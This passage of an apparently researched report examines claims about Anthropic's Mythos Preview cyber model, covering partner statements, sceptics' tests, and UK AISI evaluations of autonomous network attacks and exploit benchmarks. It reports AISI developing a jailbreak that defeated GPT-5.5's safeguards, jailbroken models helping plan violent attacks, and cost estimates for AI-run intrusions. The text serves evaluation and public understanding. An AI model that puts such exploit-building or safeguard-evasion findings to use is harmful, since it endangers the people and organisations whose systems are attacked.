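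Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and $125 per million output tokens. Most of the promised support was therefore Anthropic's own product, which presumably cost the company less than list price to provide. Still, at the prices Anthropic gave for its OpenBSD search, $100 million would pay for about 5,000 similar searches.

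To prevent misuse, Anthropic relied mainly on choosing its users carefully. Its software monitored conversations for signs of misuse, such as someone building a computer worm, but did not block these requests, because defenders need to do much of the same work as attackers. Anthropic planned to block them in models for general release, and to test the new safeguards first on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. It also promised a public report within 90 days on what the partners had learned and fixed.

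The case for this arrangement is that the partners maintain software used by billions of people, so each flaw they fix early protects many others. But the organisations left out faced the same future attackers without the head start. They could still use older models, as Carlini and colleagues encouraged them to do. The team reported that it had used Opus 4.6 to find serious flaws almost everywhere it looked.

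### What the partners had tested

Many of the partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. Their statements mostly agreed with Anthropic's, but few contained anything an outsider could count.

On 17 April, Palo Alto Networks' product chief, Lee Klarich, published the company's *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026). The guide reported that the new models had done "a full year's worth of penetration testing effort" in less than three weeks. Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Klarich also described the models combining two medium-severity flaws and one minor flaw into a single critical attack.

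Klarich compared three weeks' work to a year's, but didn't say how many people would normally do that year's work, or how many confirmed flaws came out of the three weeks. The saving in labour might be much smaller than the seventeenfold saving in time, because hundreds of Palo Alto Networks' engineers had been assessing the models and working out how to use them. The company had also tested OpenAI's newest models, and Klarich did not separate their results from those of Mythos Preview.

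In Microsoft's *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (2026), Tom Gallagher, who runs the company's security response centre, reported "substantial improvements relative to prior models" on CTI-REALM, Microsoft's own benchmark, but gave no scores. CTI-REALM tests detection engineering, the work of building ways to spot attacks. This is a different skill from finding or exploiting flaws, so the result can't confirm Anthropic's central claims. On finding flaws, Gallagher put recent models, when paired with good tools, at a level "approaching experienced human security researchers", whereas Anthropic claimed that models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans.

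Cisco had tested Mythos Preview on its own products. In Cisco's launch post, Anthony Grieco, its chief security and trust officer, called the findings "illuminating" but gave no details or figures. He may have withheld them because a company won't advertise serious vulnerabilities in its own products before fixing them, so their absence is little evidence either way. Cisco later wrote that it was changing how it modelled attackers with AI because of its experience with Mythos Preview, which suggests that the tests had found something.

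CrowdStrike's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) contains no test results, although the company wrote that it had assessed the model. According to CrowdStrike, the assessment "confirms" that AI becomes more powerful when combined with threat intelligence, visibility into every device in a company and fast enforcement, all of which CrowdStrike sells. Google Cloud announced that it was offering the model to selected customers and described it as high-performing, but reported no security tests of its own.

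### What they predicted and sold

The partners were bolder about the future. Grieco said in a launch statement, reprinted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that AI had crossed a threshold and "there is no going back". Cisco expected attackers to have the same capabilities soon. Microsoft repeated Anthropic's warning that these capabilities would not remain unique to one company. Only Klarich gave a timeframe, writing that models with advanced hacking skills would be commonplace within six months, or by about mid-October. He expected attackers to build autonomous agents that did in minutes what had once taken skilled people days or weeks.

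Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, described much the same thing as if it had already happened. *Anthropic launches Glasswing AI cyber coalition with partners* (Salmon, 2026) quotes Zaitsev as claiming that the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it has collapsed, and that "what once took months now happens in minutes with AI". Zaitsev gave no data for this. Anthropic's own exploits took hours at best, and in one case just under a day, in a laboratory with no victim to find or break into. Attackers had used React2Shell within hours, but Zaitsev's claim covers every flaw, not just the most attractive ones.

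Companies sold products and services alongside these forecasts. Klarich advised companies to detect and respond to attacks in under ten minutes, called a Palo Alto Networks product the gold standard for doing so, and ended the same post by launching a new service, Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense. By May, Palo Alto Networks was telling customers in *A New Era of Security* (2026) that the window to prepare was closing. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sold access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services.

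The partners' agreement is weaker evidence than eleven separate endorsements would normally be, because Anthropic had picked them, all of them had received the model on its terms, and the security companies would have found it awkward to announce that the threat was modest. The partners may still have been right. They had used the model, and the customers they were warning would eventually be able to use something similar and judge for themselves.

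Companies outside the programme could not check the results. Julian Totzek-Hallhuber of Veracode, which sells software for finding flaws in code, told Salmon that the results were impressive but "hard to test or validate in real environments" while so few organisations had access. He added that flaws also have to be fixed, which Veracode's research had found took organisations more than five months on average. At that pace, ten times as many reports would mostly add to a company's backlog of unfixed flaws.

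### OpenAI's answer

On 14 April OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a version of the existing GPT-5.4 model, trained to refuse fewer requests from people doing legitimate security work. It could also take apart compiled software, the form in which most commercial programs are distributed, and look for flaws without the source code. OpenAI published no scores comparing it with Mythos Preview. The announcement was mainly about who could use existing capabilities, so it's poor evidence that OpenAI had caught up.

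OpenAI offered tiered access through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February and was now expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. People who passed an identity check got the ordinary models with fewer refusals. Those willing to give further proof that they worked in cyber defence could apply for higher tiers, the highest of which included GPT-5.4-Cyber. The basic check involved a photo of a government identity document, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026). Willison, an independent software developer, read the new model as a reply to Mythos and found the announcement hard to follow.

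OpenAI objected in principle to Anthropic's approach, without naming the company. It did not think it right to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted objective criteria and automated checks instead. This is a reasonable complaint on behalf of a hospital or small software company that is unlikely to be invited into Glasswing. But an identity check doesn't show what someone will do with the model. OpenAI seems to have accepted this, because it also wanted to monitor how people used its models, and it warned that it might limit access where it couldn't see the user or the purpose.

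OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. The companies disagreed more about general release. OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough for broad use of its current models and expected them to suffice for more powerful ones coming soon, while Anthropic wanted better safeguards before releasing anything like Mythos. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into its own three-tier programme, which security professionals could apply to join.

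### The briefings in Congress

On 23 April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI told Axios that it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. Anthropic said its briefing was part of its regular contact with congressional staff.

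Because the sessions were classified, the public knows little more than the topics. A committee aide told Axios that they covered the new models and their implications for the security of critical infrastructure, such as water and power systems. They also touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Such copying would affect how long restricted access can work, because a company's vetting of its customers is of little use once somebody else has a copy of the model.

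The alarmed quotations from members of Congress in the same story are about an earlier briefing on jailbroken models, which users have tricked into ignoring their safety rules. The presenters had shown how such models could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing, and Representative August Pfluger called what he had seen "very scary". These remarks don't show whether lawmakers found the evidence on hacking convincing. Axios also quotes no security company on the briefings. The companies' public statements that month were mostly for customers, and on the day of the House sessions CrowdStrike announced a new business venture.

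### Two readings on the stock market

Investors had first treated Mythos as bad news for security companies. Security shares fell on 27 March, the day after Fortune's story about the leak, and Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) names Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike among the companies whose shares dropped sharply. Investors apparently feared that a general-purpose model able to find and fix flaws would replace products that customers were paying for. Security shares rose after 7 April, as if investors now expected the same model to bring these companies business.

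Anthropic had meanwhile named both firms as partners, which made it look less like a competitor. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, took the optimistic view, telling Salmon that AI was "creating the largest security demand driver since enterprises moved to the cloud".

The fear of replacement was probably overdone from the start. Finding flaws in code is only a small part of what these two companies do. They mostly sell software that watches computers and networks for intruders, and customers would need more of it if attacks increased. Kurtz's version depends on attacks increasing, or at least on customers expecting them to. A few days of share prices aren't enough to show which explanation investors had in mind, particularly as prices also move with the rest of the market.

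On 23 April, CrowdStrike announced Project QuiltWorks, a coalition to help companies find and fix the flaws that AI models were uncovering. Its members included the consultancies Accenture and EY, IBM's security services arm and OpenAI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supplied models, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Project QuiltWorks coalition to tackle AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026).

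## April and May 2026: the case that the danger was exaggerated

The companies behind CrowdStrike's coalition and the other products launched that spring assumed that Anthropic's warning was broadly right. Within a week of the announcement, several security researchers and critics of the AI industry were arguing that the warning was exaggerated. Some doubted that Mythos Preview was much better than other models, while others doubted that better models would make much difference to attackers.

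### Evidence from the seller

In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) called the launch "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points uncritically. Four days later, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and David Lie compared the published evidence to a film's highlight reel. The 198 reviewed reports did not show how often the model had flagged harmless code. If it raised thousands of false alarms, skilled people would still have to sort through them.

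Anthropic later reported that reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were of high or critical severity. False alarms were therefore not the main problem, at least among reports that had passed the model's own filtering, but the severity estimate based on the 198 reviews had been too generous.

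Schneier and Lie also expected the model to do worst on software unlike its training data, such as that in medical devices and industrial controls. This did not reassure them, because an attacker who knew one of those fields well could supply the expertise the model lacked, and Anthropic's own engineers might not have it either.

Davi Ottenheimer reviewed the Mythos Preview system card in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on his security blog, flyingpenguin. He found that seven of the card's 244 pages covered hacking, and that none of the seven gave a count of zero-days. The figure of "thousands" appeared only in Anthropic's launch posts. He added that six days after the launch, no Glasswing partner had confirmed any specific finding.

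Ottenheimer mainly criticized the Firefox test, which used ready-made bugs and had no sandbox. The missing sandbox was also Gary Marcus's first complaint in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic*, posted the day after the announcement. They were right that it matters. In the real browser, an attacker would need another flaw to reach the rest of the computer, so the 181 successes would not have been enough on their own to take over somebody's laptop.

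But the system card had disclosed this limit, and Anthropic had evidence besides the Firefox test. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, an otherwise critical response from the security start-up AISLE, Stanislav Fort called Anthropic's most advanced exploits "genuinely sophisticated". One of them chained four browser flaws and did escape the sandbox, though readers had only Anthropic's account of it.

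Ottenheimer made a sharper point by comparing Mythos Preview with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper model. Sonnet had picked out the same two promising Firefox bugs but could not exploit them. Without those two bugs in the set, Sonnet's results improved and Mythos Preview's fell sharply, so Ottenheimer considered the two models indistinguishable. He dismissed the remaining difference as "mechanical follow-through". But exploiting bugs was the step Stamos had thought AI had yet to master, and Mythos Preview could do it repeatedly with the two best ones.

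He also argued that the model succeeded only "where defenses are absent", since the simulated networks it had compromised lacked monitoring and ran outdated software. He described those networks fairly, but his argument doesn't fit Anthropic's test on open-source projects, where the model took full control of ten fully patched programs. Poorly defended networks are also common outside laboratories, as the slow response to React2Shell had shown.

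Marcus called the model only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. The computer scientist Cal Newport took a similar view in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on the CyberGym security benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered solid progress but not a nightmarish leap. The same scores also mean that the failure rate fell by about half. CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger a crash when given a description of a known flaw, so it doesn't measure how well the model finds new flaws or builds complete exploits.

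### What AISLE showed its models

Many of the sceptics relied on Fort's experiment. AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs flaws using whichever model suits the task, so it benefits if customers think the harness matters more than the model. But Fort also reports that since mid-2025 AISLE had found more than 180 published vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, including all 12 fixed in one release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

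Fort gave small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. For the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, he gave each model only the function that contained the mistake, explained that it handled login credentials arriving over the network, and pointed out which value came from the sender. He then asked whether the function had any security vulnerabilities. The models had no tools and answered in a single reply.

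All eight models recognised the flaw, a fairly simple failure to check that incoming data would fit in the space reserved for it. The smallest model used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, against $25 or more for Mythos Preview. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one of the eight, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, reconstructed the whole chain of mistakes. Another recovered part of it, and a third called the code robust. The prompts often included hints such as "consider wraparound behavior", which points to the arithmetic that makes the OpenBSD flaw possible.

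In these tests, Fort had already chosen the code for the models to examine. An operating system contains a great many functions, nearly all of them harmless, and a useful model must pass over those as well as notice the flawed one. Soon after Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower showed one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They caught the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run on both versions.

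Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them vulnerable. A model that caught all ten but also flagged two-thirds of the others would produce about 6,660 false alarms. The real rate would probably be much lower, because a repaired function looks a lot like a vulnerable one and most code doesn't. But even a 2% rate would produce about 200 false alarms for ten real flaws.

Fort accepted that his results were an upper bound on what these models could do unaided, but he argued that a good harness, including Anthropic's, narrows the search and filters out false alarms. "A thousand adequate detectives", he wrote, would find more than a brilliant one who had to guess where to look. The comparison with Anthropic is only partly fair, because Mythos Preview had to search whole files with no hint about the kind of mistake.

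AISLE then tried the harder task of searching an entire codebase. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that a simple tool called nano-analyzer, running small models, repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with the 3.6-billion-parameter model. The tool also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is better evidence than the original experiment, although AISLE already knew which flaw the tool should find. In June, AISLE counted three published FreeBSD vulnerabilities for itself and three for Anthropic in the same release cycle. That count excludes any vulnerabilities that either company had not yet made public.

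The experiment provides weaker evidence about exploits, because AISLE did not build any. The models it tested could discuss in general terms how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, but none found Mythos Preview's way around a limit on how much data the attacker could send at once. Several proposed alternatives, which AISLE never ran. Fort thought Mythos Preview's real advantage was in this kind of invention, though he expected the gap to narrow if the small models had tools.

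Other sceptics made the result sound stronger than it was. Schneier wrote that AISLE had replicated Anthropic's finds with older, cheaper models, and Ottenheimer wrote that eight models had reproduced the showcased bugs. In fact, seven of the eight had failed to recover the full OpenBSD flaw. Newport listed the experiment twice, once as Fort's work and once as a report by the head of Hugging Face. A reader pointed out under the article that the head of Hugging Face was quoting AISLE. Newport then added Schneier's similar conclusion. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traced Marcus's doubts to the same experiment. Because these well-known critics relied largely on one experiment, their agreement added little evidence beyond it.

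### One flaw in curl

The most striking result from a project outside Anthropic's control came from curl, a tool and code library for transferring data that runs in billions of phones, cars and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it. Someone with access scanned curl's code for him, and he received the report on 6 May.

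Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the scan covered 178,000 lines and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent some hours on the five and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. The scan report also described about twenty bugs that the model had not classified as vulnerabilities, and few of these were false alarms.

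Other AI tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's, had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. The new report was modest by comparison, and Stenberg concluded that the hype about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that Mythos found flaws at a more advanced level than earlier tools.

But those tools may have left Mythos Preview little to find. Stenberg made this point himself, writing that the first tools had "many more and easier bugs" available. If a program has almost no flaws left, an excellent model and a merely good one will both find very few.

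But curl still had many flaws. In late June, the project fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release, its most ever, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). Four were of medium severity, and one had been in the code since March 2001. AISLE (2026), which had found six of the 18, credited Stenberg's post with setting off the wave of research that found the rest. In October, the project brought a release forward to fix 22 more, including the first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, as Stenberg reported in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

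The May scan had therefore missed flaws that other people and tools found within weeks. This strengthens Stenberg's case against that scan, but it is weaker evidence about the model. Anthropic had run its harness about a thousand times on OpenBSD, whereas curl got one initial scan, and the method note in the curl report describes copies of the model reading the code without running it to test suspected flaws. The later finds came from a much larger search. Stenberg (2026) reports in *A curl audit by Aisle* that AISLE's engineers alone spent about a year on curl and accounted for 35 published vulnerabilities.

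Anthropic's later, free scanning service for open-source projects found far more in curl, though little of it was serious. In November it sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic rated 44 of them low and one medium. Stenberg found that 41 were real problems, but he called their severity trivial and wondered whether to stay in the programme.

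### The pile of unfixed flaws

SecurityWeek noted in June that there were no public reports of anyone successfully exploiting a curl flaw in a real attack. So even a steady supply of new flaws in software that runs almost everywhere need not lead to break-ins. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, went further and questioned whether finding more flaws would matter at all.

Lindner told Fortune, "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*). He said companies found them every day and had a pile that they never fixed. He pointed out that over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, though this is weak support for his point because the maintainers had had little time to fix them. Lindner added that attackers may not need a software flaw, since they can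 impersonate an employee's boss or an IT worker.

Reuters found similar views among practitioners in a report of 20 May, which Insurance Journal republished as *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). An experienced vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos said that AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with for months if not years". The difficulty was checking the bugs, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official now at the security company Halcyon, said that most threats still didn't rely on AI. Ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's data and demand payment, were already completing attacks in under an hour. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought governments'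 reactions went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects.

Curl's maintainers faced the bottleneck that the early user described. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that the project was receiving more than one security report a day in late May, about double the rate of 2025. The reports were better than ever, so he could not just throw them out, and he was spending almost all his working days on them. By October the key maintainers were overloaded, and they decided that people should report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone could help, and only serious ones in private. Stenberg (2026) described this as part of a survival strategy in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

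All this is good evidence that defenders were short of time to fix things, but it doesn't show that attackers would gain little from better models, because attackers don't have to fix anything. An attacker can ignore the 99 flaws that are hard to use and work on the hundredth. Lindner's pile is also a list of possible targets, and the skilled labour needed to write an exploit for each flaw had partly protected the companies with such piles. If AI made exploits easier to write, the pile would become more dangerous even if nobody found another flaw.

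The early user conceded that Mythos Preview needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which lowered the barrier to entry. Zach Lewis, the security chief of a health sciences university in St. Louis, shared this worry and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that attackers would no longer need a background in coding, because they could send an agent to do the work. The ransomware gangs Kaiser described were already fast, but most people who would like to run one lack their skills.

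Reuters described early fears about the model as "looking overstated a month after its release", but Anthropic had released it only to organisations it had chosen, so a month without a catastrophe showed little about what criminals would do with it. Cisco's Grieco told Reuters that getting the most out of the model took serious computing power and a rigorous harness, and compared an unprepared user to a cyclist in a Formula One car. Those requirements would hold back many attackers at first. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street saw the same barrier but expected the industry to overcome it "pretty quickly".

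### Doubting Mythos and doubting the danger

Many of the people who attacked Anthropic's announcement were themselves worried about AI and hacking. Schneier dismissed the launch as public relations, but in the same post he wrote that everyone who was panicking was "correct about the problem" and that only the timing was uncertain. He had also contributed to an emergency briefing that urged security chiefs to act at once. He continued to doubt the model, saying in a later interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, that the evidence for a step change was lacking.

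Marcus felt that "we were played", but in an earlier post, *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he had praised Anthropic's restraint and called for government oversight and an international treaty. Stenberg warned that projects that didn't scan their code with AI were leaving flaws for attackers to find. Lindner expected China to have a comparable model in five or six months and an open-source version to exist within a year or two, close to what Kramer had told CNN.

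These positions are consistent because one can doubt that Mythos Preview was special without doubting that AI would help attackers. The first doubt can even be a reason to worry more about attackers. If small open-weight models can find serious flaws in operating systems, then attackers already have such models, and Anthropic's careful choice of partners protects much less than it seemed to. Ottenheimer described the capability as "table stakes" for any reasoning model and treated this as a reason for calm, but if the description is right, it is a better reason to hurry.

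Both doubts can be held consistently, and some of the practitioners who spoke to Reuters came close to doing so. Models had been good at finding flaws for months without a disaster, so perhaps a shortage of known flaws had never held attackers back. This argument works fairly well for discovery but less well for exploits. The AISLE experiment had not shown that cheap models could keep up on exploits, and Epoch AI concluded in June that Mythos Preview had made its clearest advance there. If attackers had not yet had cheap, reliable help with exploits, the absence of a disaster before April was weak evidence about what would happen once they did.

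## April to June 2026: what testers and early users found

The critics' fairest complaint in April was that nearly all the evidence about Mythos Preview came from Anthropic. That month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first substantial measurements from outside the company. AISI, a government body with no security product to sell, had been tracking the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with older models on the same tests.

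### A company with twenty computers

AISI's capture-the-flag tasks have four difficulty levels. At the hardest, expert level, a model may have to take apart a compiled program, exploit a memory error, break faulty cryptography or unpack disguised malware. No model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

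Each puzzle tests only a few skills, so AISI had also built a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a company network of around 20 machines in four sections, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. The agent starts inside the network without any passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

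Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

The simulated company was an easy target because it had no defenders or security software, and the agent faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended one. AISI hadn't tested any hardened networks, but Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported the result as a finding that the model can't reliably attack them.

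Mythos Preview failed on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial equipment.

### Three successes against two

A few weeks later, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* concluded from this that OpenAI's model was nearly as good as Anthropic's. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* described the two models as equal.

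Ten runs are too few to show which model is better. If each run is an independent attempt with a fixed chance of success, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and two in ten with a rate of about 6% to 51% (95% Wilson intervals, a standard method for small samples). Two models that each had a 25% chance of success would get different scores about four times in five. AISI would have needed nearly 300 runs of each model to have a good chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 20% one.

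The expert puzzle scores don't show a clear difference between the models either. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, which is within the margin of error, though Axios wrote that GPT-5.5 had outperformed its rival. Mythos Preview had scored 73% in AISI's April results, so its own score had changed by more than the gap between the two models. By mid-May AISI was also reporting 3 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5 on the range, which eliminated the difference the press had discussed.

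The results are better evidence that both models were more capable than earlier ones. GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4% on the expert puzzles, and no model had finished the range before April. Anthropic had expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, according to Axios, but OpenAI released one within a few weeks.

GPT-5.5 was also on general sale, with safeguards meant to refuse malicious requests. AISI's researchers spent six hours developing a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Anthropic's defenders therefore had less of a head start than Project Glasswing had seemed to offer, since a determined attacker might already have had access to a comparable model.

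### How far persistence gets an agent

AISI's tests with rising token budgets are the best available measure of the persistence that CNN had attributed to agents. A token budget limits how much an agent can read, think and try, so raising it shows what the agent can achieve by working longer.

AISI and the testing company Irregular published early results in March. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 20 to 40 million tokens added about as much as going from 10 to 20 million.

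*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 71 puzzles for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. On the puzzles, all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off at a low score, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top, probably because it had few steps left to complete.

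These agents could keep going for so long partly because of compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of an agent's history with a summary. The agents also received feedback from the harness on whether they had succeeded. That is realistic for breaking into a machine, because an attacker can see whether the break-in worked. It would be much less realistic for choosing which documents to steal, a task at which Peña had thought the models were weak and which none of these tests measured.

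No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have concluded that no model could do it. The number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in proportion to the time it would take a person, so tests with a small token budget miss the long attacks that matter most.

AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, it fell at first as the budget rose, then climbed again because some runs continue long after the agent has made a fatal mistake. An attacker would do best to stop a run near the budget where the cost per success is lowest and start a new one.

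Some early users thought budgets of this size would be too expensive for many attackers. In the March tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Mythos Preview cost much more. At its full input price of $25 per million tokens, an attempt using 100 million tokens would cost $2,500. If three attempts in ten succeeded, each completed attack would cost roughly $8,000. Discounts on text that the agent rereads would lower that estimate, and output tokens, which cost five times as much as input tokens, would raise it. A criminal gang hoping for a large ransom could afford these costs, but someone attacking thousands of small businesses probably couldn't.

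Since nobody was watching these networks, the results don't test Matin's claim that defenders would easily catch such attacks.

### Newer versions and shorter doubling times

AISI's April results came from an early version of Mythos Preview. In May it reported on a newer version, which Anthropic had also given to its partners. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with three successes for the early version, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could still be luck, but no earlier model had finished Cooling Tower, and other tests of exploit-writing also suggested that the newer version was more capable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that a model can improve noticeably without getting a new name.

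In the same post, AISI revised its estimate of the pace of progress. It measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long an expert would need for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

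The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gives estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and data from METR, a non-profit that measures progress on programming tasks, implied 4.2. But AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks, and just six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so the tests couldn't measure how much further the model could go.

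AISI later estimated that the trend for models of the past year was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. For the best models, the larger budget raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is partly guesswork.

Commercial testers had the same problem. David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's agents had beaten every public benchmark within four weeks, and that Armadin had considered them useless by the end of 2025. But he thought testers were "very far away from measuring" whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

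### Harder tests of exploits

The sceptics' case had been weakest on exploit development, and harder tests of it appeared in May. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported Mythos Preview's results on three benchmarks. Anthropic published the results and ran the Claude models itself, but university researchers led the work on two of the benchmarks, and the makers of one, ExploitBench, checked Anthropic's transcripts.

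ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and has to build an exploit. Software awards points for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw up to running the attacker's own code. Unlike Anthropic's Firefox test, ExploitBench keeps V8's own sandbox on.

All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview regularly got out of V8's sandbox. It ran its own code for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the same harness, though one did for two flaws with a private harness. For one flaw, Mythos Preview built an almost perfectly reliable exploit, while the publicly known ones worked only some of the time. The exploit followed a plan that Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had once discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complicated.

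Even complete success on this test would give an attacker control of only one browser tab. The browser's outer sandbox would still separate the attacker from the rest of the computer, so the critics' objection is weaker but still partly valid.

ExploitGym covers a wider range of software. Its 898 patched flaws include some in the Linux kernel and in many open-source programs, and a model gets two hours to exploit each. Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The main test ran with several standard protections switched off, so the rates are higher than they would be on a well-configured machine. But perhaps a third of the flaws can't give an attacker control at all, which lowers the rates.

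ExploitGym counts a success only if the model uses the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured another 69 flags through other weaknesses, bringing its total to 226, compared with 36 for Opus 4.6. The researchers reasonably excluded these because they wanted to measure the exploitation of particular flaws, though a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

Anthropic developed the remaining benchmark, SCONE-bench, with outside researchers. It tests whether a model can both find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and pay out cryptocurrency. The test used 12 contracts that thieves had robbed after 1 January 2026, later than any of the models' training data. With eight tries at each, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12. It took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model, but with only 12 contracts, that gap depends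 heavily on how much money one or two of them held.

These tests and AISI's results are strong evidence that Mythos Preview was more than a small improvement in exploiting flaws. But most of the tests gave the model a known flaw, so they are much weaker evidence that it was also better at finding new ones.

### What the early users counted

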